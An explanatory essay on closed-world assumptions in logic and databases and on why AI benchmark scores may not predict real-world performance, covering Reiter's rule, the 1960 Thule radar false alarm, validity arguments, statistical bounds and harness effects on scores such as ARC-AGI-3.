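# Closed-world assumptions in AI evaluation and overtrust in benchmark results

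## What a closed-world assumption is

In logic and database theory, a closed-world assumption is the rule that a statement counts as false if a record neither contains nor implies it. An open-world assumption leaves such a statement unknown. Readers of test results for artificial intelligence (AI) systems face the same choice. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, run in a fixed environment and scored by a fixed rule. It leaves out most of what a system will encounter in deployment, when people use it for real work. A reader who takes the score as a forecast of performance in deployment assumes that these omissions make no difference.

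An omission of this kind caused a false alarm in 1960. On 5 October, the American early-warning radar station at Thule, Greenland, detected the rising moon and reported a Soviet missile attack. According to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, the Air Defense Command's declassified history, the station had entered initial service only days before. The moon crossed the lower of the station's two radar beams and, twenty minutes later, the upper one, which set off the highest alarm level at the command centre in Colorado. Staff there treated the alarm as false because no predictions of impact followed. Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) adds that international tension was fairly low and that Khrushchev was in New York at the time. Wright's *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015) points out that accounts differ on how calm everyone was.

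Radar echoes from the moon were already known. Project Diana's *The Moonbounce Zeitgeist* dates the first success of a purpose-built effort to bounce radar off the moon to 10 January 1946. The planners had also considered natural sources of error. Ray records that the requirement of November 1957 required the builders to reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena, but the moon was not on the list. Its echoes took 2.6 seconds to return, according to Time's *Reaching for the Moon*, and on the screens they looked just like echoes from much nearer missiles. Engineers then kept moon echoes out of the computer, and the next false alarms came from vehicles driving near the reflectors, signal generators used by maintenance crews, and satellites and their fragments. Each source was fixed separately, after it had caused false alarms.

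### Reiter's rule

The computer scientist Raymond Reiter named the closed-world assumption and gave it its exact form. His *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977), a technical report that appeared in print the following year, compares two ways of answering a database query. Under the open-world assumption, the only answers are those that can be proved from the database. Under the closed-world assumption, if a plain positive statement about named things, such as "flight 101 goes from Boston to London", cannot be proved from the database, we infer its negation. The historian Paul Edwards uses "closed world" in a separate sense, for the computerised outlook of the Cold War.

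A small timetable is enough to see it work.

| Flight | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | Boston | London |
| 102 | Boston | Paris |
| 203 | London | Rome |

We can add a rule to the table: if a flight goes from X to Y and another goes from Y to Z, a passenger can travel from X to Z. No row lists a journey from Boston to Rome, but flights 101 and 203 together with the rule prove that a passenger can make it, so this conclusion holds under either assumption. No row lists a direct flight from Paris to Rome, and no rule yields one. Under the closed-world assumption, we conclude that there is no such flight, while under the open-world assumption we can't tell whether there is one.

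The closed reading is the sensible one for timetables, and it saves a lot of writing. Four cities allow twelve directed routes, and the table lists three. Under an open-world reading, it would also need nine entries saying that the other routes have no flights. With 200 airports, there are 39,800 possible directed routes. But the shorter table works only if the people who keep it enter every flight. One textbook titles its section on the subject *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, which is perhaps the better name because it makes that condition explicit.

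The rule can also produce a contradiction. Suppose an entry reads "flight 310 goes from Boston to either Madrid or Lisbon". Neither destination can be proved from the database, so under the rule the flight goes to neither, which contradicts the entry. Reiter showed that this cannot happen in Horn databases like the timetable above. In the simplest case, these contain only plain facts and if-then rules with a single positive conclusion.

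*Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory* (Reiter, 1981) lists two assumptions that usually accompany the rule. Domain closure assumes that the database includes every individual that exists, and unique names assumes that different names refer to different things. The unique names assumption fails when airlines sell seats on one aircraft under two flight numbers, because a program that counts flight numbers will count that aircraft twice. Domain closure is the assumption relevant to Thule, because the designers' model did not include the moon at all.

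A third reading, the local closed-world assumption, treats some tables as complete and leaves the rest open. Suppose the airline adds a table of delays, which staff fill in as they hear of them, and flight 102 is not listed there. Under a fully closed reading, we would rashly infer that the flight is on time. A fully open reading avoids that mistake, but then we can no longer conclude from the timetable that there is no direct flight from Paris to Rome. If we treat only the timetable as complete, we can still conclude that there is no such flight, while the punctuality of flight 102 remains unknown.

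*ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) states all three readings in their current form and tests whether language models can follow them. In one example, a rule permits a service to deploy if it has passed its tests and has approval. The record shows that Service F passed its unit tests but doesn't mention approval. The claim that Service F may deploy is unknown under the open reading and false under the closed one. Under the local reading, it is false if the prompt declares the record complete for the statement in question, and otherwise unknown. The prompt always tells the model which reading applies.

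The benchmark puts 320 such scenarios under each of the three readings, for 960 questions. The right answer changes with the reading in 192 scenarios. The other 128 are controls, in which the record settles the answer under every reading. Across six models, overall accuracy ranged from 71.18% to 99.86%. When Belardinelli and colleagues counted only the 192 scenarios that change, and gave credit only for getting all three versions right, the range became 18.23% to 99.31%. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 93.61% to 77.43%. A program that ignored the instruction and always read gaps the same way would get all 384 control questions right and half of the remaining 576. It would score zero on the stricter count but 70% overall, only about one point below Llama 4 Scout's 71.18%.

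Models had the most trouble with the local reading, mostly because they answered "unknown" where the prompt had declared the record complete and the answer was therefore "false". Mistral Medium 3.5 got 56.95% of these cases right and Llama 4 Scout 4.51%. In a version where the model had to approve, deny or ask for more information, five of the six models made needless requests in more than a fifth of the cases that called for a denial. DeepSeek V4 Flash also made the reverse error. Given one complete source and one partial one, it treated a gap in the partial source as a denial in about 30% of the relevant cases. All six models come from DeepSeek, Mistral and Meta, so the results are limited evidence about the strongest systems now in use, and Llama 4 Maverick's near-perfect score shows that a language model can do the task well. The results do show that following a stated rule about missing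 information is a separate skill from reasoning over the facts given.

### From databases to tests

The machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich uses the phrase "closed-world design" for systems that engineers build around a fixed list of categories. *AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024) describes an example from his own work. Biologists judge the health of a stream partly by which insects live in it. Entomologists collected 100 specimens from each of 54 groups, and the team trained an image classifier that identified them with about 90% accuracy. That figure was a poor guide to how the classifier would perform on samples from a real stream, because a net also brings up leaves, rubbish and insects from outside the 54 groups. The United States has about 1,200 species of freshwater insect, and the world has about 76,000. In 2011 the team estimated how well the system could distinguish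 specimens in the 54 groups from those outside them. When the system was set to make the two kinds of error equally often, each error rate was 20%. Dietterich concluded that the classifier was not usable until someone solved that problem.

Dietterich distinguishes what a system can represent, what its designers know, and what might occur. People knew about the stray insects, and about the moon in the 1960 case, but the systems could not represent them.

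A benchmark has several parts at which this can happen, and ClosureBench, being small and well documented, is a convenient one to take apart.

The benchmark's tasks are questions that a script generated from templates in eight settings, including hospital access and cloud deployment, all in uniform English. This makes the answers easy to verify, but it leaves out paraphrase, contradictory records and questions with disputed answers.

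The distribution is how often each kind of case occurs relative to the others. Controls make up 40% of the scenarios because Belardinelli and colleagues chose that share rather than taking it from a real workplace. The program that always reads gaps the same way scores 70% on this mix. The same program would score 50% with no controls and 90% if controls made up 80% of the test.

The harness is the software that supplies the model's prompts, tools and memory during a test. Here it is little more than a prompt that specifies how to treat missing information and how to format the answer. This leaves out a large part of ordinary work, where nobody tells the model whether the record it has is complete, and finding out is often harder than the rest of the job.

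The environment is whatever the system can act on, such as files, websites or a person it communicates with. ClosureBench has almost no environment. Some versions imitate an agent, which is a system that takes actions over several steps, but even in these the model runs no tools and changes nothing, so it never has to deal with the consequences of an error.

The last component is the grader, the rule, program, model or person that decides whether an answer counts as correct. A script reads one field, compares it with the stored answer and marks anything it cannot parse as wrong. A needless request for information and an unjustified approval lower overall accuracy by the same amount, though a hospital would be unlikely to consider them equally serious.

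None of this is a criticism of the benchmark. Belardinelli and colleagues say that their results measure adherence to stated rules rather than general real-world reasoning, and cannot replace tests of deployed systems. Readers make the closed-world assumption when they see "93.61%" and expect about that rate of success in an office.

Calling this a closed-world assumption extends Reiter's term by analogy. Under his rule, whatever is not in the database is false. A benchmark has no such rule for missing facts, but its reader makes the same kind of inference, usually without stating it. The reader goes from "the test contains no sign that a different kind of user would change the result" to "a different kind of user would not change the result". The reader is worse off than the database user because nobody can list everything that a test leaves out. Reiter's rule operates over a known vocabulary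 of flights and cities, so anyone can list the statements that it makes false.

The local version of the assumption applies best to benchmark results. A reader with good evidence that question order does not affect the answers can rule out that factor while leaving other omitted factors open. Each factor ruled out this way needs its own evidence, just as someone must confirm that the flight table is complete before a missing row can mean that no such flight exists.

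### Program, model and world

The most general argument about such gaps predates modern benchmarks. Smith, then at Xerox and Stanford, wrote it for a 1985 symposium on unintentional nuclear war. He was criticizing program verification, the branch of computer science that tries to prove programs correct. He describes a model that sits between the computer and the world. To build a system that gives drugs to patients, a designer first decides what to represent, perhaps body weight and absorption rate, and ignores the rest, such as the patient's taste in music. The program works in terms of that model, but it acts on the world, which includes everything the designer ignored. For the same reason, traffic lights that detect cars by their metal miss bicycles, which have too little iron to trigger them.

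A proof of correctness compares two descriptions, both written in the terms of the model, so a proof about the Thule software would have given no reason to expect trouble from the moon. The specification describes what the program should achieve, and the program describes how. Smith's example is a program that splits a number C into two factors. The specification requires A and B such that A × B = C. Given 14, a program that returns 1 and 14 satisfies it, and a valid proof will confirm this. The programmer wanted 2 and 7 but forgot to exclude 1. If the specification is amended to exclude 1, −1 and −14 still pass. Smith therefore proposed calling such results "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". He argued that systems commonly fail in the relation between the model and the world, which no theory covers.

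He extended the point to simulation. A simulation is defined in terms of a model, so running a program in one tests whether the program fits the model, but not whether the model fits the world. He thought that people trust programs in practice because of a long record of tolerable reliability where they are used, and a missile-defence system could never have that record before it was needed.

The philosopher and computer scientist Peter Ladkin thought that Smith had claimed too much. In *Limiting Program Verification*, Ladkin (1996) accepts that a proven program may fail to do what its makers intended, as he says almost everyone in software engineering does, but he denies that this dooms verification in general. He argues that some systems need no simplified model of the world. If a program is required to compute the greatest common divisor of two small whole numbers, its subject matter is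 mathematics, and a proof can cover it completely. A description can also leave things out without distorting what it describes. For example, "my jacket is red" is true or false whatever one says about the pockets.

Ladkin also objects that if designers had access to the world only through models, as Smith holds, they could never tell whether a model resembled the world. Yet engineers know that a scale aeroplane in a wind tunnel reproduces the airflow of the real one. They must therefore have some access to the world other than through models, and in some cases they could put what they know straight into the specification.

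For systems that depend on fallible parts or people, Ladkin recommends a conditional specification. One proves that the system will do P unless the hardware has failed, or that it will behave as specified if its human operators follow their instructions. He notes that parts of the Airbus A320 crew manual already had a formal specification. He grants that making sure the condition holds is harder, but that is a separate task from the proof.

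Ladkin has the stronger argument on the universal claim, since one provable system is enough to refute "never". But his concession matters more here. He names the drug dispenser and the missile early-warning system as cases where nobody may be able to establish precisely that the system's function matches what its users want, and he calls requirements the logical weak point. This is close to the point Smith most needed to make about the moon. The argument from access shows that people can compare a model with the world, but not that they will think of the right comparison, and at Thule they had not. Military modellers later developed procedures for making such comparisons, which they called validation.

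A benchmark plays roughly the role of the specification here, but it has an advantage over a proof because somebody runs the system, and tasks taken from real records bring in some of the world. The choice of tasks and the scoring rule are still part of the model. Ladkin's conditional form suits benchmark results well. Stated with care, a score means that if cases arrive in these proportions, through this harness, in this environment, and this grader's verdict is the one that matters, then the system succeeds at the reported rate. Someone who makes the closed-world assumption takes that rate to hold without those conditions.

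The statistician Leonard Savage described a version of this problem in decision theory in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In his example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and holds a sixth, which may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. Savage's table for this choice has two states of the world, egg good and egg rotten, and leaves out everything else that might matter to the cook. He called a simplified model like this a "small world". The grand world would settle every question the person cares about, and Savage thought it ridiculous to try to plan in it. He admitted that he could give no sharp rule for choosing a small world and left the choice to judgement and experience. He also showed that a small world can satisfy every axiom of his theory and still yield probabilities that disagree with those of the grand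 world. A buyer who chooses between two AI systems by their benchmark scores is using a table of this kind. The scores can be consistent with one another while the odds the buyer infers from them are wrong for the buyer's own office.

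## From a test score to a claim about real use

A buyer who sees a 90% benchmark score and expects about 90% in real use is relying on a rarely stated argument with five premises.

1. The score is a good estimate of how often the system succeeds on tasks like those in the test.
2. The things that the test held fixed, such as the user and the wording of requests, either make no difference or have the same values in use.
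3. Each kind of case makes up the same share of the work in use as it did in the test.
4. The real environment, including any opponent, behaves as the test environment did.
5. The grader counts an answer as correct when it gives users what they need, and only then.

Therefore, the system will succeed about as often in use as it did in the test.

Suppose a company wants an assistant to answer customers' emails about their bills. It tests one on 1,000 old emails, and the assistant handles 900 correctly. Every prompt in the test included the customer's account number, which real customers often forget to include, so premise 2 is doubtful. The old emails date from spring, but complaints about heating charges arrive mostly in January, which casts doubt on premise 3. The test included no billing database outages and nobody who kept rewording a false refund claim until the assistant accepted it,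 and premise 4 would require the same of real use. The grading script checked the amounts but not whether a customer could follow the explanation, so premise 5 is doubtful too.

The five premises together are enough for the conclusion, but it can be true even if some of them are false. The effects of two false premises may cancel out, or the system may do better in use than in the test. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) points out that an AI agent that can do a task may still fail it in a benchmark because it hits a request limit or a CAPTCHA. Showing that a premise is false therefore removes the reason to expect 90%, but it doesn't by itself give a reason to expect less.

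The philosophers Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the general form of such arguments as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M of a set of models F, together with some assumptions A, supports an inference I. Someone who makes the closed-world assumption infers I from M(F) alone. Freiesleben and Zezulka take this scheme from educational and psychological testing, where one school of thought holds that validity is a property of a particular interpretation of a score, not of the test. On that view, the company's 90% could be good evidence about next week's emails but poor evidence about January's.

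### What statistics can support

Statistics helps most with premise 1, because the test itself supplies the data. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample from an unseen, infinite population of questions. If each task is passed or failed, a score s on n tasks has a standard error of √(s(1 − s)/n), and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. For the billing assistant, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/1000), or about 0.95 percentage points, so the interval is 90% plus or minus 1.9 percentage points.

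This formula assumes that the tasks are independent. If many of the emails came from the same few customers, the assistant would tend to get whole groups of them right or wrong, and the 1,000 emails would contain less information than 1,000 independent ones. Miller shows that allowing for such grouping made the standard error about three times as large on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. A correction of that size would widen the company's interval to nearly six points either side. The methods are decades old, but *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for applying them, notes that the literature has mostly reported scores without error bars.

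Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that together justify the step from a score to expected performance on new cases from the same source. The test data must be independent of the model, the cases must be independent draws from one distribution, and there must be enough of them. Counting the cases helps only with the third condition. Nobody can test the second directly, and when a benchmark's builders did not sample from a defined population, it is unclear which population the interval describes.

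The phrase "tasks like those in the test" is also less definite than it sounds. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) explains the difficulty with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green. It is also "grue", Goodman's word for things that are green if examined before some future date and blue if first examined after it. Both descriptions fit all the evidence, but they lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date. Similarly, a model that answers legal questions when the prompt contains the relevant text may be good at legal reasoning, at answering questions about a text in front of it, or at recognising patterns in questions from familiar sources. These descriptions lead to different expectations about how the model will perform when a lawyer asks for research into current law. Another thousand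 questions written from the same template may not help us choose between them.

Testing the other four premises statistically requires data from the deployment or from a new experiment. The company could compare the emails it receives over a year with those in the test, repeat the test with the account numbers removed, or ask customers to judge a sample of the answers that the script marked as correct. But someone must first suspect that the season, the account number or the clarity of the explanation matters. People who want false refunds will also change their emails after they see how the assistant responds, so last month's sample may be a poor guide to next month's emails.

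### Why a larger sample may not help

Suppose that one in ten of the company's real emails comes with a photograph of a bill, and that the test contained no photographs. To isolate this one gap, assume that the remaining 90% of emails are just like those in the test and that everything else about the argument is sound. If the assistant succeeds on a share q of the emails with photographs, its overall success rate is

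0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × q = 81% + 0.1q.

Since q can be anything from 0% to 100%, the success rate in use may be anywhere from 81% to 91%. Sampling error on the original 1,000 emails widens this range to roughly 79% to 93%. Testing on 100,000 emails of the same kind would narrow it to 80.8% to 91.2%, but adding more could never bring it below ten points, because none of these emails contains a photograph.

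Testing the assistant on a hundred emails with photographs would help far more. If it handled 60 of them correctly, the company could estimate its success rate in use at 87%, give or take about two points. This estimate depends on knowing that 10% of emails come with photographs, which the company can learn only from its own mail. If the share were 30%, the original test alone would leave a range from 63% to 93%.

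A general bound covers any such mismatch between test and use. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same set of cases. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no cases in common. Let P be the distribution of cases in the test and Q the distribution in use, and let ℓ(z) be the loss on case z, from 0 for a complete success to 1 for a complete failure. Then

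|E_Q[ℓ] − E_P[ℓ]| ≤ TV(P, Q),

where E means the average under the named distribution. In words, the expected loss changes by at most the total variation distance.

The bound follows from a short argument that Xu (2020), in *Continuity of Generalized Entropy and Statistical Learning*, uses to prove a related theorem. If there are finitely many kinds of case, the difference in expected loss is the sum of ℓ(z)(Q(z) − P(z)) over all of them. P and Q each add up to 1, so subtracting ½ from every loss doesn't change this sum. The adjusted losses lie between −½ and ½, so the sum is at most ½ Σ|Q(z) − P(z)|, which is the total variation distance.

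In the billing example the distance is 0.1, so the bound allows a success rate between 80% and 100%. The earlier range was narrower because we assumed the other emails kept their proportions. The general bound does not rely on that assumption, so it also covers cases where the photographs replace exactly the emails the assistant used to get wrong, or only emails it used to get right.

The bound is useful when someone has reason to believe the distance is small, but the distance is hard to measure. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) notes that finite samples do not give accurate estimates of it for arbitrary distributions. The paper adds that the distance often exaggerates the problem, because it counts every difference between the two settings, including those that don't affect the classifier's errors. As a substitute, the paper proposes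 training a second classifier to tell test cases from cases in use. The more easily the second classifier can tell them apart, the further apart the two settings are.

This needs cases from the new setting, but nobody has to mark the right answers. The resulting guarantee is informative only if some classifier could do well in both settings, which unmarked cases cannot establish. The right answers may also differ between the settings. Ben-David and colleagues give the example of a spam filter trained on one group's mail and then given to a new user, who receives different mail and may also disagree about what counts as spam. Their basic bound has a separate term for such disagreement. The simpler bound above has none because it relies on premise 5, that the same answer incurs the same loss in both settings.

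### Construct and external validity

Researchers usually discuss these questions in terms of external validity and construct validity. External validity is how far a result holds for people, places and conditions outside the study, so it covers the premises about fixed variables, the mix of cases and the environment. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability people say it measures. It matters most when someone infers an ability from a score and then uses that ability to predict performance in real use. For example, someone might argue that a model scored well on a language-understanding benchmark, so it understands language, so it will understand our customers.

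A test can have one kind of validity without the other. The company's test might be an excellent measure of the ability to read bills and still predict January's results poorly, because the mix of complaints changes that month. Or it might predict next week's results well even though nobody can say what ability it measures.

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) criticise arguments that use a test score as evidence of a general ability, and then use that ability to support a claim about real use. The title refers to a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the world, and finds a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. Raji and colleagues compare the museum with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of English-language tasks. Researchers had come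 to treat these as measures of progress towards general vision and general language understanding.

Much of Raji and colleagues' evidence concerns how the contents of benchmarks were chosen. GLUE's builders gathered 30 proposals in an informal survey of colleagues and narrowed them down mainly on practical grounds, such as licences, formats and whether existing systems still had room to improve. In ImageNet, 45% of the photographs came from the United States, 1% from China and 1.2% from India. The objects also tend to be in the centre of the picture, which is often not the case in ordinary scenes. Yet in January 2021 Microsoft presented a model's score on SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, as an important milestone toward general AI. Raji and colleagues think that adding more material to such benchmarks would not help. They recommend benchmarks for specific, well-defined tasks, and other methods,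 such as audits and error analysis, for broader questions.

This is a strong argument against calling the scores general, because nobody had chosen the tasks to represent general ability. It is weaker evidence of how badly the scores predict performance elsewhere. The later ImageNet evidence that Freiesleben and Zezulka review is mixed. Models that rank higher on ImageNet also tend to rank higher on other image-classification tasks, but their absolute scores fall sharply even when the data change only a little. The scores may therefore help a buyer more in choosing the better of two models than in predicting how often the model will be right.

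Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined construct validity across a much larger set of benchmarks. They began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model narrowed them to 522. Twenty-nine experts read those and kept the 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models. For each article, one expert answered a list of questions about what the benchmark measures, its tasks, its scoring and the claims made from it, and a second expert simplified the answers into categories.

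| What the reviewers looked for | Share of the 445 articles |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| At least some tasks drawn at random from a defined set | 17.1% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| A comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Evidence for the benchmark's construct validity | 53.4% |

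Of the articles that defined their subject, 47.8% defined a contested term, such as "harmlessness". The choice of tasks can also limit what a score shows, in ways that are easy to overlook. Some benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, a mathematics contest that bans calculators. The questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a high score does not predict how well a model will perform on problems with larger numbers.

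The percentages are approximate. When a second reviewer coded a random 46 of the articles, agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that AI companies release without peer review, which may include some that buyers see most often. The counts cover only what articles report, so a benchmark published without evidence of validity may still predict well, though readers would have no way of knowing. Still, most readers of a new benchmark probably get little help with any premise, since even random sampling and error bars, which require no access to a deployment, are rare.

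### Combining separate studies

Readers often try to fill the gaps by combining evidence from several studies, which can mislead them even when each study is sound. Reynolds gives an example from legal research. In one study, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the test supplies the relevant text. In another, lawyers review drafts from a research tool and catch 99% of the fabricated citations. These results don't show that the reviewed memos will nearly always be reliable, because the model didn't have to find precedents in the test and the lawyers checked only for fabricated citations. If the tool misses a precedent that the court must follow on 20% of requests, a fifth of the memos will have a serious defect even though both figures are correct.

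Combining results can fail even when two studies cover the same systems and requests. Reynolds describes a case in which reviewers catch 90% of defective drafts on average but do worse with the systems that score highest. In an invented example, a weak system produces 90 defective drafts and a strong one produces 10 from the same requests. The weak system mostly invents citations, and reviewers catch 85 of its 90 defective drafts. The strong system mostly omits a precedent, which is harder to notice, and reviewers catch 5 of its 10. Overall, they catch 90 of the 100. Someone who applied that 90% rate to the strong system would expect reviewers to miss one defective draft, but they miss five, as many as from the weak system.

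A firm can avoid much of this by leaving the question of ability aside. It can take a sample of its own requests, run them through the whole procedure, including the lawyers' review, and count the defects in the final memos. Reynolds calls this replacement, because the new evidence replaces the argument from the benchmark. This evidence supports only that firm's use of that tool on those kinds of request, which may be all the firm needs.

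### Contamination, optimisation and noise

A score can also mislead for reasons unrelated to what the test leaves out. Contamination means that a model was trained on the test questions or close paraphrases of them. Optimising for the test means that developers made choices because those choices raised the score. Sampling noise is the error from using a limited number of questions. Contamination and noise affect premise 1, because they make the score a poor estimate even for tasks like those in the test. Closure, the reliance on a closed-world assumption, is a separate problem, because a score can be an accurate estimate for such tasks and still be a bad forecast for the office.

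Testing the model on new, secret questions written to the same specification can help distinguish contamination from noise and gaps in coverage. If contamination inflated the old score, the model should do worse on the new questions. Bean and colleagues report such a drop for GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, and consider contamination the likely cause. Adding more questions reduces noise, but testing the model on a thousand new billing emails without photographs would not show how well it handles emails with them.

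Optimisation is harder to classify because it can make a score misleading in two ways. A developer who tries fifty versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest score has probably selected partly for luck on those particular questions, so the score would probably fall on fresh ones. A developer who trains a model on thousands of tasks in the benchmark's format really does make it better at tasks of that kind. Its score would hold up on fresh questions, and any weakness would appear only when the work took a different form. Kapoor and colleagues argue that this is now a common risk. A task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough to train on, and developers increasingly train models on tasks that resemble benchmarks. Such training makes the closed-world assumption less safe because it can raise performance on the test without an equal gain elsewhere.

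The re-creation of ImageNet could be classed as a case of optimisation for the test or of a change in the images. By 2019 researchers had been comparing their models on the same ImageNet test images for years. Recht and colleagues, whose study Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss, collected a new set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Well-known models did about 11% to 14% worse on it, although their ranking stayed the same. Years of competition may have fitted the models to the old images, in which case the old scores were too high even for images of the same kind. Alternatively, the new images may have differed slightly from the old ones despite the matching procedure. In that case, the old scores were accurate for the old kind of image, and the mistake was to assume that the new collection would contain the same mix.

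Recht and colleagues favoured the second explanation. If the models had been fitted to the old images, the gap should not have shrunk over time, but it was smaller for the newer, more accurate models. This is good evidence that fitting was not the main cause, though it does not exclude a smaller contribution. Freiesleben and Zezulka still list adaptation to the test as a concern. The case also shows that "tasks like those in the test" can be hard to define, even for people trying to reproduce them from the original instructions.

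### The objection that every measurement abstracts

Every measurement leaves something out. If that alone were a fault, the objection to benchmarks would apply equally to thermometers and opinion polls. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents the practical case for benchmarks: nobody can test a system on every possible input or under every condition of use, so a representative set of examples has to serve as a proxy.

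The objection is right that omission is not a fault. A cook can ignore the colour of the flour because experience has shown that colour does not affect weight. The reader of a benchmark usually has no comparable experience with the system and the office in question. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* adds that a benchmark must capture enough of the relevant structure of deployment to predict performance reliably. Whether a benchmark does so for a given deployment is a question of fact. Relying on an answer without stating it is a fault, because people seldom check an unstated premise.

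Sellers of legal-research software relied on such a premise when they advertised their products as free of hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes produce. They based this claim on the products' retrieval of text from trusted legal databases, with the unstated premise that a system with a reliable source will report it reliably. Magesh and colleagues, whose preregistered evaluation Reynolds cites, found that the tools from both LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on more than 17% of queries. The sellers argued from the design of their products rather than from a benchmark score, but their argument had the same kind of gap.

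A defender of benchmarks might object that no one could state every premise, since the list of omitted factors is infinite. Freiesleben and Zezulka advise researchers to focus on the weakest points of the argument and to narrow the claim where evidence is lacking. Reynolds adds that background knowledge helps to show which differences could plausibly matter. This makes the task manageable, but researchers may still miss something important, as the false alarm at Thule showed.

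How much checking is needed also depends on the decision. Treating every untested factor as a likely failure is as unjustified as ignoring it. If the billing company needs the assistant to handle at least 75% of emails, the missing photographs do not matter, because the assistant would still handle around 81% if it failed on all of them. If the company needs 88%, it has to test some photographs first.

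## Variables that benchmarks hold fixed

A fixed variable is anything that could change the result of a test but takes one value throughout it. If a company tests a model with one piece of software, one time limit and one style of prompt, each of these is a fixed variable. So is how long a system has been running, which mattered for the Patriot missile battery. Premise 2 of the argument from score to use concerns these variables, and the evidence on it has to come from people who reran the same test with something changed.

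### The harness

The harness plays a small role in a short question-and-answer test. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* uses the example of GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions with four options each. Popular testing libraries word the questions differently and set the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, anywhere from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, tried several prompts and temperatures on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied about as much when Epoch AI repeated the test with a single implementation, so the six-point range does not measure the effect of the prompt.

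The harness affects scores far more when the model has to act. SWE-bench Verified gives a model real problems from software projects, and the harness determines which tools the model can use to read, change and run the code. According to Epoch AI, switching the harness alone changes the score by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

ARC-AGI-3 shows an even larger effect. Its two-dimensional puzzle games come without instructions, so a player has to discover both the rules and the goal by acting. The score compares a player's actions with a human baseline rather than measuring the percentage of games won. People can solve all the games, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public ones.

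OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces the poor results of the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model to the benchmark's official harness. After every action, this harness discarded the model's private reasoning. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarises a long record so the model can continue from the summary. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

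OpenAI sells the interface it recommended, so its result needed an independent check. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* provides one for a newer model on a set of games that is not fully public. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, published it in September 2026. ARC Prize first ran GPT-6 Astra in its Standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It then ran Astra in a Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction.

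| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

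ARC Prize's headline scores for Astra were 62.7% through the same minimal interface as every other developer's model and 99.9% with memory features that OpenAI designed for it. The runs also differed in effort, with the first at max and the second at high. At max effort, Astra scored 98.6% with the memory features.

The figure that better predicts performance depends on the product. OpenAI says that ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex retain reasoning and use compaction, so the Provider Adapter result is closer to what their users get. A firm that writes its own software around Astra and passes along only visible notes should expect something nearer the Standard result. Both figures still measure performance on puzzle games, which ARC Prize says have deterministic rules and closed-ended goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world.

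News reports soon mixed results from the two harnesses, comparing Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol, its predecessor, had scored in the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site's own launch coverage did this without a caveat. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, still far above Sol, but the mismatched comparison added about 37 points to the gain.

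Readers also can't correct a Standard score by adding a fixed number of points, because the gap between the two harnesses varies with reasoning effort. In the table, the gap is 36 points at max effort, 45 at high and more than 80 at low. Effort seems to matter a great deal in the Standard harness but hardly at all in the Provider Adapter, where every score is already close to the maximum. Someone who had studied only one harness would have drawn a false general conclusion about how much reasoning effort helps on these games.

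### Provider and budget

A model's benchmark score can depend on which company runs it. Developers of open models publish the trained weights, and many firms sell access to the models. Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond on several open models through different providers, kept everything else constant, and found that every model's score varied by provider. Some providers rejected requests because of rate limits, and others returned empty or shortened answers. One provider did not receive the instruction about reasoning effort, so the model performed the same at all three effort levels.

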